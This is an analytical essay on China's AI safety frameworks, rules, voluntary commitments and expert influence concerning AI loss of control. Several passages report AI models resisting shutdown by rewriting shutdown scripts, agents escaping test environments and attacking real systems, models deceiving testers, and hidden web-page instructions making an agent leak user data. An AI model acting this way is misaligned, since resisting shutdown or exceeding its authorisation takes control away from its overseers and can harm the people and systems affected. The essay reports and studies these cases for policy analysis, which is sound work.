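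Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen said models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's actions in a virtual space now have effects in the real world.

TC260 kept its basic priorities despite these worries. The opening section of 3.0 still calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). On catastrophic risks, the same section asks people to "actively study" guidelines that everyone could agree on, which falls far short of limiting development. The preface also presents the document as part of the effort to answer Xi's four questions.

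### The passages side by side

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principle | None | A new fifth principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | Same title, now beginning with agents and ending with human control |
| Where the extreme case appears | Last item under ethical risks | Among the new derivative risks | Escape from human control is still a derivative risk |
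| What could bring it about | The fast development of AI | A sudden leap in intelligence | Self-improvement, which TC260 says has already begun to appear |
| Models that evade control while doing a task | Not discussed | Not a main theme in published accounts | A flaw of models themselves, with reported cases |
| Main remedies | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, one-click control | Monitoring, warning and emergency response; a risk-management framework for agents |

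The wording became somewhat more alarming over the three editions, but the bigger change is that TC260 came to describe loss of control as something engineers can observe and test for. It also widened the term, so a company could satisfy much of the material on agents by managing passwords and permissions well, without researching whether a very capable model would obey its operators.

### Who wrote them?

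The CAC guided the work on all three editions, but the bodies that organised the drafting changed.

| Version | Who organised the drafting | Other known contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | TC260 | The official English text has no acknowledgements |
| 2.0 | CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre | Government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei |
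| 3.0 | TC260, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre | Other specialist bodies, research institutes and companies |

The information on version 2.0 comes from the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, and from Sheehan and Singer's description of the acknowledgements. The information on version 3.0 comes from the announcement carried by Xinhua.

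None of these accounts lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue or Zeng among the drafters. Sheehan and Singer name two companies that contributed to version 2.0 but describe the other contributors only by type, so Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences could be among them. Even if one of those institutions took part, that would be weak evidence that any of the four men did, since both have thousands of researchers and could have contributed through someone who has never worked on frontier risk.

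CNCERT/CC's role may explain some of the remedies. It normally responds to attacks on computer networks, a field where early warnings, isolation and emergency shutdown are already familiar ideas. It could have come up with circuit breakers without the scientists' advice. The same might be true of the passages on agents' credentials and permissions in 3.0, although different bodies organised that edition.

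The change of organisers also suggests that the fifth principle had support beyond one team. TC260 introduced it while CNCERT/CC was in charge and kept it when two other bodies took leading roles. The CAC, which guided both editions, presumably wanted it included.

The original sentence in 1.0 mentions self-replication, the search for power and self-awareness. The first two were among the red lines that Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng signed in Beijing in March 2024, six months before 1.0 appeared. But TC260 had already told developers to watch for self-replication in its February 2024 technical document. Self-awareness was not among the Beijing red lines. It was central to the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, but it is also a common theme in films and newspapers. The sentence could therefore have come from several places, including a drafter's general reading.

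Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that scholars were still debating AI governance intensely while the government had become more cautious, and that many of the scholars' discussions seemed to have little effect on policy. It also described the annual Frameworks as a way for the CAC to remain influential without issuing new binding rules.

### How Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun explained 2.0

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave a much stronger reading of 2.0 than a quick look at its list of risks would suggest. According to Jiang, Hong wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. The Straits Times reported the same explanation from an expert commentary on the CAC's website, which also mentioned a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". The newspaper did not name the commentary's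 author, but it was probably Hong.

Hong considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in 2.0. In Sheehan and Singer's translation of the commentary, Hong wrote that 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and gave as examples the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. TC260 had already included both in 1.0 a year earlier, though Hong is right that they carried more weight in 2.0.

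In a commentary published on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, described a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. According to Jiang, Wang also thought the new group of derivative risks went beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" (the use of information to influence what people think). The group extended AI safety to social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival.

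This is an unusually clear statement that AI safety means more than content security, and it appeared on the website of the regulator most concerned with content. But Wang probably exaggerated how much changed between 1.0 and 2.0. TC260 kept the structure of 1.0, and most of the risks in 2.0 are unrelated to loss of control. Wang also named national security and social stability before the survival of humanity when describing the "bottom line" that the framework should protect.

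Of these commentaries, Wang's has the closest tie to the scientists, through Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory belongs to CnAISDA, which Yao, Xue and Zeng help to lead, and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had been warning about loss of control since 2024. This tie is indirect and is not evidence that Wang or the laboratory helped to write the framework. The commentary does show that the CAC was content for readers to connect its framework with human survival.

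The people responsible for 3.0 described it in more practical terms. In China Central Television's report on the release, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, worried about gaps in routine testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

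Neither of them mentioned self-improvement or an escape from human control in the remarks the broadcaster quoted. Journalists may have left such comments out, or the two may have preferred to discuss what Chinese companies can act on now. The public explanation of 3.0 was about ordinary compliance, although the document's preface contains the strongest warning in the series.

### A Chinese or a foreign audience?

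If the Frameworks were mainly for foreigners, the passages on loss of control might be diplomacy, written to show that China is a responsible power. Some of TC260's actions support this reading. It wrote 1.0 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, and it has published each edition in English. The English text takes up considerably more of 3.0's 130 pages than the Chinese text does. In that edition, the committee also calls on countries to use the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new body that Xi promoted in Shanghai.

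Officials and state media have presented the documents in the same way. A CNCERT/CC official quoted by China Daily said that 2.0 would deepen consensus on AI safety and ethics, and Lin described it in the English edition of *Science and Technology Daily* as a guideline for "global collaboration". Li Yangchun said that China's approach offered a practical reference for governance worldwide and stressed helping developing countries.

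Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that 2.0 was mainly for a Chinese audience. The CAC released it during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, even though diplomats were about to gather at the United Nations. At the UN meetings, China instead launched an initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. Sheehan and Singer gave even more weight to the fact that 1.0 had led within four months to a draft list of Chinese technical standards, which is useful to developers and standards committees but not to diplomats.

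The release of Framework 3.0 fits their argument. TC260 presented it at the opening of the 2026 cybersecurity week in Jinan, and state television told domestic viewers it was about testing and corporate responsibility. Wen said the document was not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when supervising AI products.

The intended audience may differ from passage to passage. The sentence in 1.0 about AI seizing control came with almost no workable remedy, so it could have been more useful to a foreign delegate than to a Chinese engineer. The pages on agents in 3.0 are full of details about credentials, tools and memory that only developers and their regulators need. As TC260 added this kind of technical detail, the case for dismissing its interest in loss of control as diplomacy became weaker.

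Chinese officials do not necessarily share Zeng's fear of extinction. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported the day after version 3.0 came out that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, in contrast with the American debate about whether it could threaten humanity. The remedies in all three Frameworks are consistent with that view, because a government would choose monitoring, grading and stop buttons if it expected control to be possible.

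Some foreign readers have still used the warnings in their own arguments. In October 2026, Thorbecke cited the passage on self-acceleration while arguing that the United States and China should slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

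## What must Chinese AI developers now do about these risks?

By December 2026, a company that wanted to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public had to register it and test it for 31 risks, which did not include loss of control. Officials had named loss of control in guidance on AI agents and in plans for future standards, but no rule in force is known to require a developer to show that people can stop its model.

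Zhang Linghan, the law professor who sat on the UN advisory body, acknowledged in an interview that China's frontier AI rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhang said the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese.

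| Text | Force | Is loss of control named? | Must companies test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, with the 2025 national standards | Binding in practice | No | No |
| Ethics-review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Only as "controllability" | No set test known |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Yes, as "operational loss of control" | No set test known |
| Emergency-response guideline, September 2025 | Advice | No | No |
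| Cybersecurity Law, new Article 20 | Law, but the tasks fall to the state | No | No |
| TC260's standards plan, January 2025 | Plan | Yes | Only if a standard follows |
| CAICT's safety benchmark, February 2026 | Voluntary | Yes | No, companies apply |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Covers "frontier safety research" | No |

### What a company has to test before launch

In April 2025 China's standards administration issued three national standards on generative AI, which took effect that November. They are officially "recommended", but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* explains that companies have to treat them as requirements, because a provider must submit supporting documents, including its keyword lists and test questions, when it registers.

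The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to particular fields. A company has to filter its training data for all of them, then fine-tune the model on at least 200 examples of each. It also has to monitor what users type and filter the model's answers.

TC260's technical document of February 2024, an early version of one of these standards, included a passage on frontier risks, including deception, self-replication and weapons. The drafters removed the passage when they gave the text more force by turning it into a draft national standard, and they did not restore it in the final version. One possible reason is that the document had set no tests whose results a company could submit.

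Stricter enforcement of the existing standards would do little to reduce frontier risk, and much of it would be censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The standards do cover some misuse, since TC260 counts a chatbot that shares hacking techniques as a content problem.

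Developers also do not have to register a model until they offer it as a public service. In an article in *Science*, legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote that China regulates companies that provide AI services and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. Concordia AI reports that they suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. Currently, a developer that uses its newest model only to help build the next one has no public service to register. Xue and Zheng described this situation when they warned about self-improvement.

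The ethics-review measures of April 2026 could apply to such a project. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final text dropped, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But a company can use its own committee for the first review, and in spring 2026 CAICT and another standards institute were still planning the guidance on how to assess risks. A committee could approve a project after checking for bias and privacy without asking whether the model resists shutdown, though a serious review of "controllability" could include that question.

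### Emergencies and the amended Cybersecurity Law

TC260 published a guideline on AI emergencies in September 2025, five months after Xi asked for an emergency-response system. It covers harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems. Under the guideline, companies should grade each incident from one to four by the business loss, the harm to society, and the importance of the affected services and data. They should also form a response team, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators.

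The guideline does not mention loss of control. If an agent disabled the script meant to stop it, engineers would struggle to categorize the incident, because nobody would have attacked the system, leaked data or produced illegal text. They could still use the same response team and contacts at the regulator, and Concordia AI expects these arrangements to be useful for frontier risks later. The suggested ways to contain an incident include suspending the service and retraining the model.

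The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law has far more legal authority but requires less of companies. The new Article 20, in the law's chapter on "support and promotion", commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI found no new duties for developers in it.

### The standards TC260 plans to write

In January 2025, TC260 listed possible standards for putting Framework 1.0 into practice, including some on loss of control. The committee published Framework 2.0 that September but had not updated the list to match by April 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

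A new working group may speed this up. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced WG9, which covers AI safety and is chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. His deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. Previously, one group covered AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results.

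Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year: the grading of AI applications, the assessment of companies' security capabilities, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Loss of control was not a separate item, although work on agents and guardrails could cover part of it. Zhou, who worries about frontier risk, now leads the drafting, but the first tasks are mostly about products already on sale. Concordia AI, which reports on this process, has since joined WG9 and now takes part in it.

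### Rules for agents

Regulators began treating agents as urgent early in 2026, when a program called OpenClaw spread quickly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, CNCERT described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the program leak its user's data. That month the Ministry of State Security also published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the program's dangers, which got more than a million views on one social network.

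TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. It mostly covers leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help with loss of control. But the report is research, and companies don't have to follow it.

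The CAC and other agencies went further in May. In joint guidelines on agents, they named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times. This is the closest any Chinese regulator is known to have come to imposing a duty on loss of control, but the newspaper's Reuters report mentions no threshold, required test or penalty. "Operational" also suggests failures during an agent's ordinary work, which would probably include deleting the wrong files.

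The CAC can act faster and more firmly when it understands the harm. It published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025 and final, binding rules in April 2026. From 15 July 2026, companies could no longer offer virtual partners to minors, and users under 14 needed a parent's consent. But regulators weakened one requirement for practical reasons. The draft had required a person to take over the conversation when a user was at risk of suicide, while the final rules require only "necessary intervention measures". Regulators will probably be at least as reluctant to require tests for loss of control until companies can run them cheaply.

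### Three drafts and no AI law

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law. Its 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan argued that the approach was changing, not stalling, and that lawmakers would first amend existing laws and pass small, targeted rules. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

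Scholars have not waited. Three groups have written model laws or outlines, and they treat extreme risk quite differently:

- **The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.** In an outline of version 4.0 of its model law, this group would make developers monitor, assess and take technical measures against catastrophic crises, including those caused by "technical loss of control". The duties would extend to agents.
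- **The China University of Political Science and Law.** Scholars here produced a draft in 2024. In early 2026 they named misuse and loss of control as extreme risks and called for safety standards, warnings, emergency procedures and accountability.
- **Nanjing University.** This 13-page "basic law" of April 2026 sorts AI mainly by use. It bans some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treats others as high-risk, such as AI in critical infrastructure. Concordia AI's summary does not mention loss of control.

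If lawmakers adopted the first group's proposal, preventing loss of control would become a legal duty. But none of these texts has official force, and any general law faces organised resistance. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the "conditions are not ripe" and that a comprehensive law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Concordia AI was still reporting on experts' drafts in October.

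### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments that CAICT had drafted through an industry alliance. CAICT's January 2026 report puts the number of signatories at 22. The commitments cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research into frontier safety. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on agents.

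Some evidence suggests that companies have acted on the first set. In July 2025, 18 of them disclosed 43 practices across six areas, an average of between two and three per company. These included how they organise safety teams, conduct red-teaming and respond to emergencies. The companies described their own work, and CAICT recommended future testing to confirm that such disclosures were true and that the measures worked. The disclosures are therefore evidence that companies have safety procedures, but weak evidence that the procedures are effective.

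CAICT could do some of the checking itself. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, which added a category for frontier risks such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Companies apply to take part and receive certificates. But the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the rest. CAICT also leaves companies' names out of most of its published results, so customers can't use those results to avoid an unsafe model.

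Foreign assessors have had limited cooperation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies' safety practices, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk. Voluntary promises have proved fragile outside China too. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

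### What Concordia AI's tests found

Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors frontier models from Chinese and foreign developers through benchmarks and red-teaming. It measures each model's capabilities and safety separately, then combines them in a risk index. A capable model with good safeguards can therefore have a lower risk index than a weaker model with poor ones.

In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the platform covered 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the rise over the previous year in the highest index that any model had reached:

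| Type of risk | Rise in the highest index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These figures track the riskiest model at each point, so one bad release can raise them even if most models are becoming safer. They also do not show that Chinese models caused the rise in loss-of-control risk. The report found that this risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok. In the other three categories, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier and then safer.

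By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This is consistent with the rules Chinese companies must follow. The filters they build to comply with content rules can also block requests for malware or toxins, but nothing in those rules gives them a reason to train a model to accept being switched off. This does not prove that the rules caused the difference, because Concordia AI's testing platform also covers foreign companies. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, but changes to the tests may account for some of that increase, since it had launched a new version of the platform in July.

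The most detailed public figures on a single Chinese model come from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance and could not change the findings. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails, and in 12% with them. It had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods.

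The model often seemed to recognise the shutdown experiments as tests, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to how it would behave in ordinary use. It might have behaved better for that reason, or treated the shutdown script as part of a puzzle. The gap between the two figures matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the guardrails. DeepSeek deserves some credit for paying for a test that could embarrass it when no known rule required it to.

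### Does loss of control deserve a "medium-low" priority?

CAICT's November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" risk, which is an argument for not hurrying. CAICT's January 2026 report has no such ranking. According to AI Safety in China, the researchers gave the highest rank to risks that are both serious and already visible. They ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium, one step above loss of control, and gave the lowest rank to risks such as those from applications that exist only as prototypes.

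A December 2025 lecture by Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the scientists who warned about AI, gives the ranking some support. He predicted that truly autonomous and adaptive AGI would take another 15 to 20 years, but thought that the threat from CBRN misuse had already risen from "low" to "medium".

CAICT's method gives too little weight to future dangers, however, because it considers both how likely a harm is and how mature the technology is. Harm from a technology is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so CAICT counted much the same fact twice. The ranking also applies to AGI that becomes self-aware and escapes control, whereas models that resist shutdown are a smaller problem that already exists. CAICT's January report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. The ranking predates the incidents of July and August 2026, when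 OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of their test environments.

### The case for putting development first

Some people in Chinese industry and government think caution could be dangerous if it leaves China behind. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, came close to this view in autumn 2026. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too. Thorbecke notes that he also acknowledged the need for balance. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

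The best argument for this position is that a country with weaker models may find it harder to detect and repair the flaws that stronger ones can exploit. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, though he asked for stronger AI security, not faster development. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. When it investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

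This is a good reason to build capable models, but a much weaker reason to put off safety tests. If Chinese companies followed Xu's advice, they would build the systems that pose the risk before learning how to handle it. The DeepSeek assessment suggests that he was partly right about capabilities, since the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best systems. But DeepSeek was able to learn that its model would tamper with a shutdown script without first catching up with OpenAI.

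## Did the experts cause the change?

Chinese developers still have few duties on loss of control, so any influence the scientists have had is mostly on what official texts say. If the experts caused the change, then without them the texts would have said less about loss of control, or said it later.

It is harder to show that experts caused the change than to show that their words appear in a policy text. Xue's committee probably supplied a sentence that Xi later used, but it did not change the outcome if another group of professors would have written much the same sentence that year. Experts could still have caused the change without acting alone, and without any leader sharing Zeng's fear of extinction.

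### Five tests and four grades

1. **The expert spoke first.** A warning that came after the drafting cannot have shaped the text. This test is easy to pass, because Chinese scientists have been warning about AI since before ChatGPT.
2. **The wording matches.** The rarer the shared words, the more a match proves.
3. **The expert had a documented role.** They sat on the drafting body, lectured to it, or wrote a text that it used.
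4. **A participant testifies.** Someone who took part says that an expert's advice changed the text.
5. **No simpler explanation suffices.** Officials would probably not have written the same thing for reasons of their own.

The second test needs the most care. Suppose, for illustration, that a call for "controllable" AI would appear in 90% of the drafts that experts influenced and 80% of the others. Finding the word would then be very weak evidence of influence. If a particular sentence would appear in 50% of the influenced drafts and 5% of the others, finding it would multiply the odds of influence by ten.

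Li found no settled meaning for the word shikong in writing on AI, and any drafter who worried about a machine going wrong might choose it, so it is close to the first case. The run of near-identical lines in the 2021 norms and the 2023 Initiative is much closer to the second.

In the table, "likely" means the experts' influence is more probable than not. "Plausible" means their influence and other explanations account for the text about equally well, and "weak" means another explanation accounts for it better.

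| Text | Expert spoke first? | Wording matches? | Documented role? | Testimony? | Simpler explanation? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Yes, in the 2021 norms | Very closely | Xue chaired the committee that issued the norms | None known | Explains the idea but not the wording | Likely |
| Third Plenum clause, 2024 | Yes | No, it is closer to the 2017 AI plan | The party consulted scholars but did not name them | None known | Yes: the 2017 plan, ChatGPT and new rules abroad | Weak |
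| Politburo readout, April 2025 | Yes | Partly | Zheng lectured, but his text is secret | None known | Yes: ordinary emergency planning | Weak |
| The Frameworks, 2024–2026 | Yes | Partly | None of the four is a known drafter | None known | Partly: foreign research and, for 3.0, incidents | Plausible |

The Initiative gets the best grade because of its clause on human control. Without it, the closest remaining language in Secrss's copy of the Chinese text is a call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, which is mostly Xi's 2018 slogan, so the text would have said less about people keeping control. Xue's committee deserves more credit than Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin, whose dialogues with foreign scientists, according to Tsinghua AIR, began only in the month Xi announced the Initiative. The grade is no higher than "likely" because someone else might have written a similar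 line.

Neither the plenum clause nor the 2025 readout mentions loss of control, so even a proven link to the experts would show only that they helped put AI oversight on the agenda. The readout's wording is slightly closer to the experts' warnings, but only in phrases that officials use in many fields.

The experts' influence on the Frameworks is harder to judge. A cybersecurity committee could have thought of circuit breakers by itself, but the idea of AI that copies itself and seeks power comes from AI safety research, so somebody had to bring it in. Yao is an obvious candidate. Two months before Framework 1.0, he said at the World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted by Singer and colleagues). But a drafter could also have got the idea from Bostrom or Hinton.

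No participant is known to have said publicly that any of the four experts changed these texts. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews but wrote only that one of Xi's speeches "suggests" the group may be influencing the leadership. The lack of public statements is only weak evidence against the experts' influence, because an adviser has little to gain from claiming credit for words issued in Xi's name.

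### Did the security agencies get there on their own?

China's security officials had reasons to worry about AI that did not come from Yao or Zeng, and the 2025 readout can plausibly be explained without the scientists. After the plenum listed AI among threats to public safety, a writer at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, addressed the subject in a December 2024 essay. According to Concordia AI, the writer called AI oversight a key task for the next five years and acknowledged that scientific innovation could trigger catastrophes. The writer also recommended preventing the misuse of AI in CBRN fields and making AI systems easier to interpret.

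On 28 February 2025 the Politburo held a study session on building a "safer China". Xi again grouped AI with disasters and other threats to public safety, and asked officials to prevent harm. On 15 April Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in *Qiushi*. AI was the only technology he named in a passage on technological change. He called for better risk assessment and prevention to keep new technologies "safe, reliable and controllable". Ten days later Xi used the same slogan at the Politburo's session on AI and asked for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

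This sequence does not require an AI scientist at any point, and it explains the readout better than the scientists' warnings do. It explains less well how loss of control entered official policy. The CICIR essay did not explicitly discuss the subject, and Chen's 2025 essay offered only the old slogan. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* took that slogan as a hint that Chen was concerned about losing control of AI, which is a generous interpretation because the slogan is so ambiguous.

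Chen's later writing makes the generous interpretation less likely. His April 2026 essay in *Qiushi* presented military AI as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). On 13 September 2026 he published a long article on AI in a magazine run by the CAC. He listed six risks, which the finance portal JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) reprints:

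| Risk | Chen's main concern |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours |
| Cyberattack | Models such as Anthropic's Mythos make it cheaper to find and exploit flaws |
| Espionage | Foreign agencies collect data, and Chinese users leak it to foreign AI products |
| Technology monopoly | Countries with a lead in AI withhold technology from others |
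| Social governance | Opaque algorithms increase bias and blur responsibility |
| Military affairs | AI moves from a supporting to a central role in war |

AI that escapes human control is not one of the six. Chen comes closest when he says that someone could remotely take over agent tools like OpenClaw, but a human attacker would then be in control. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) likewise reports that he wanted a comprehensive system against AI's risks, and quotes him on threats to "political, institutional and ideological security".

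The next day, TC260, which the CAC guides, published Framework 3.0, its main document on AI safety. The preface warns about self-improving AI, so loss of control appears near the front of the document, whereas the list of AI's dangers in the CAC's magazine a day earlier had omitted it. If the concern had come from the Ministry of State Security, its minister, Chen, would probably have included it in that list. He was not writing independently of Xi either. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), which translates the article, shows that Chen began by telling readers to study Xi's instructions and went through Xi's statements on AI under eight headings.

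Scholars close to the security field have gone further than Chen. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, who studies international relations at Tongji University, argued in a magazine run by the *People's Daily* that AI's existential risks belonged on the national security agenda. Two months later he told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk was more critical than national and military security. But Lu pointed to Hinton and Yao as scientists who had voiced such concerns, so his arguments are partly evidence of the experts' indirect influence.

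Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) may be a more independent example. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, asks how China should prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident". In the abstract, Weng proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and back-up systems, and compares AI to nuclear power without naming any AI scientist. A student's article is weak evidence of what senior officials think, but a state-funded project on national security law supported the work, so the subject was at least acceptable.

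### Did leaders want a seat at the table?

Foreign policy gives officials another reason to talk about AI risk. The wish to join foreign talks helped produce CnAISDA, which Singer and colleagues call "a passport to important conversations". Beijing also raised the rank of its summit envoys, from a vice-minister at Bletchley to Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, who attended the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative.

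If China had only wanted to fit in, however, we would expect it to have talked less about loss of control after the Paris summit. The summit's final statement was mainly about developing AI, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Yet Xi spoke most clearly about loss of control in July 2026, when China no longer needed to raise the subject to be included in international discussions.

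A desire to lead explains this better than a wish to join. Singer and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that American withdrawal could leave a gap in global coordination for China to fill. That September, Geopolitechs expected the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China would host, to replace CnAISDA as the country's main channel for AI safety work abroad.

Chinese state media have used the risk in this way. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), on the website of *Qiushi*, blames America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety, and cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as an example of what can follow. Meng Fanzhe's *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), a commentary in *People's Daily*, praises the open Chinese model that helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in, then promotes China's plans for global governance.

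Diplomacy can therefore explain why leaders talk about human control to foreign audiences, but not why MOST's committee included it in its 2021 norms for Chinese researchers and companies, or why TC260 described in detail in Framework 3.0 how agents store memories and use tools.

### Did AI itself make the danger obvious?

Perhaps officials would have worried about loss of control even without the experts' warnings. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and within two years American developers reported that their models had deceived testers or pretended to share human values. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company. Zhong begins with the thought that what people had long feared had finally happened, and concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

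Zhong's citations do not support the case that Chinese experts caused the change. The article gives Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control of AI completely, Elon Musk's warnings, Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paper clips, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. It names no Chinese scientist, although the party's main theory journal could easily have quoted Yao. But Hinton had given his estimate at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, in the same month that he and Yao met the city's party secretary. Chinese scientists may therefore have helped bring the argument to China, even though the article cites Hinton for it.

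The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. The break-in happened in mid-July 2026, too late to influence Li Qiang's speech in Dalian, and OpenAI's disclosure probably came too late to influence Xi's speech on 17 July. TC260 had written about AI seizing control almost two years earlier. Earlier laboratory reports could have influenced Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0, but few officials read such reports unless someone points them out and explains why they matter.

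Incidents are a very good explanation for Framework 3.0 and the commentary that followed. Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, discussed them in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (2026) in October. CAICT had tried to reproduce the behaviour in its own tests and found that, under particular conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. A year earlier, the institute's researchers had treated loss of control mainly as a distant possibility. The test results gave Chinese officials domestic evidence for the first part of the scientists' argument.

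Hu cautioned that the incidents do not prove that AI in general is out of control or that models are conscious. In some of the tests, the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary products have. Hu still called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and for retesting whenever a developer gives a model new tools or wider permissions.

Hu had also signed the July 2025 Shanghai statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which asked for safety checks before and after release. Hu therefore already had a set of proposals from the dialogues when the incidents provided new evidence. Officials could have treated the break-in as a hack or as one American company's carelessness, so someone had to explain why it was also a problem of control. Hu, who explained it, belonged to the experts' network.

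Singer and colleagues predicted something like this in 2025. They thought a major incident could quickly turn Chinese leaders' attention from promoting innovation to managing risk, and that problems with Chinese models would worry them more than problems with foreign products that most Chinese people cannot use. After Kimi K3, a Chinese model, escaped from a British test environment in August 2026, the leaders had seen both kinds of problem.

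### Did officials pick experts who already agreed with them?

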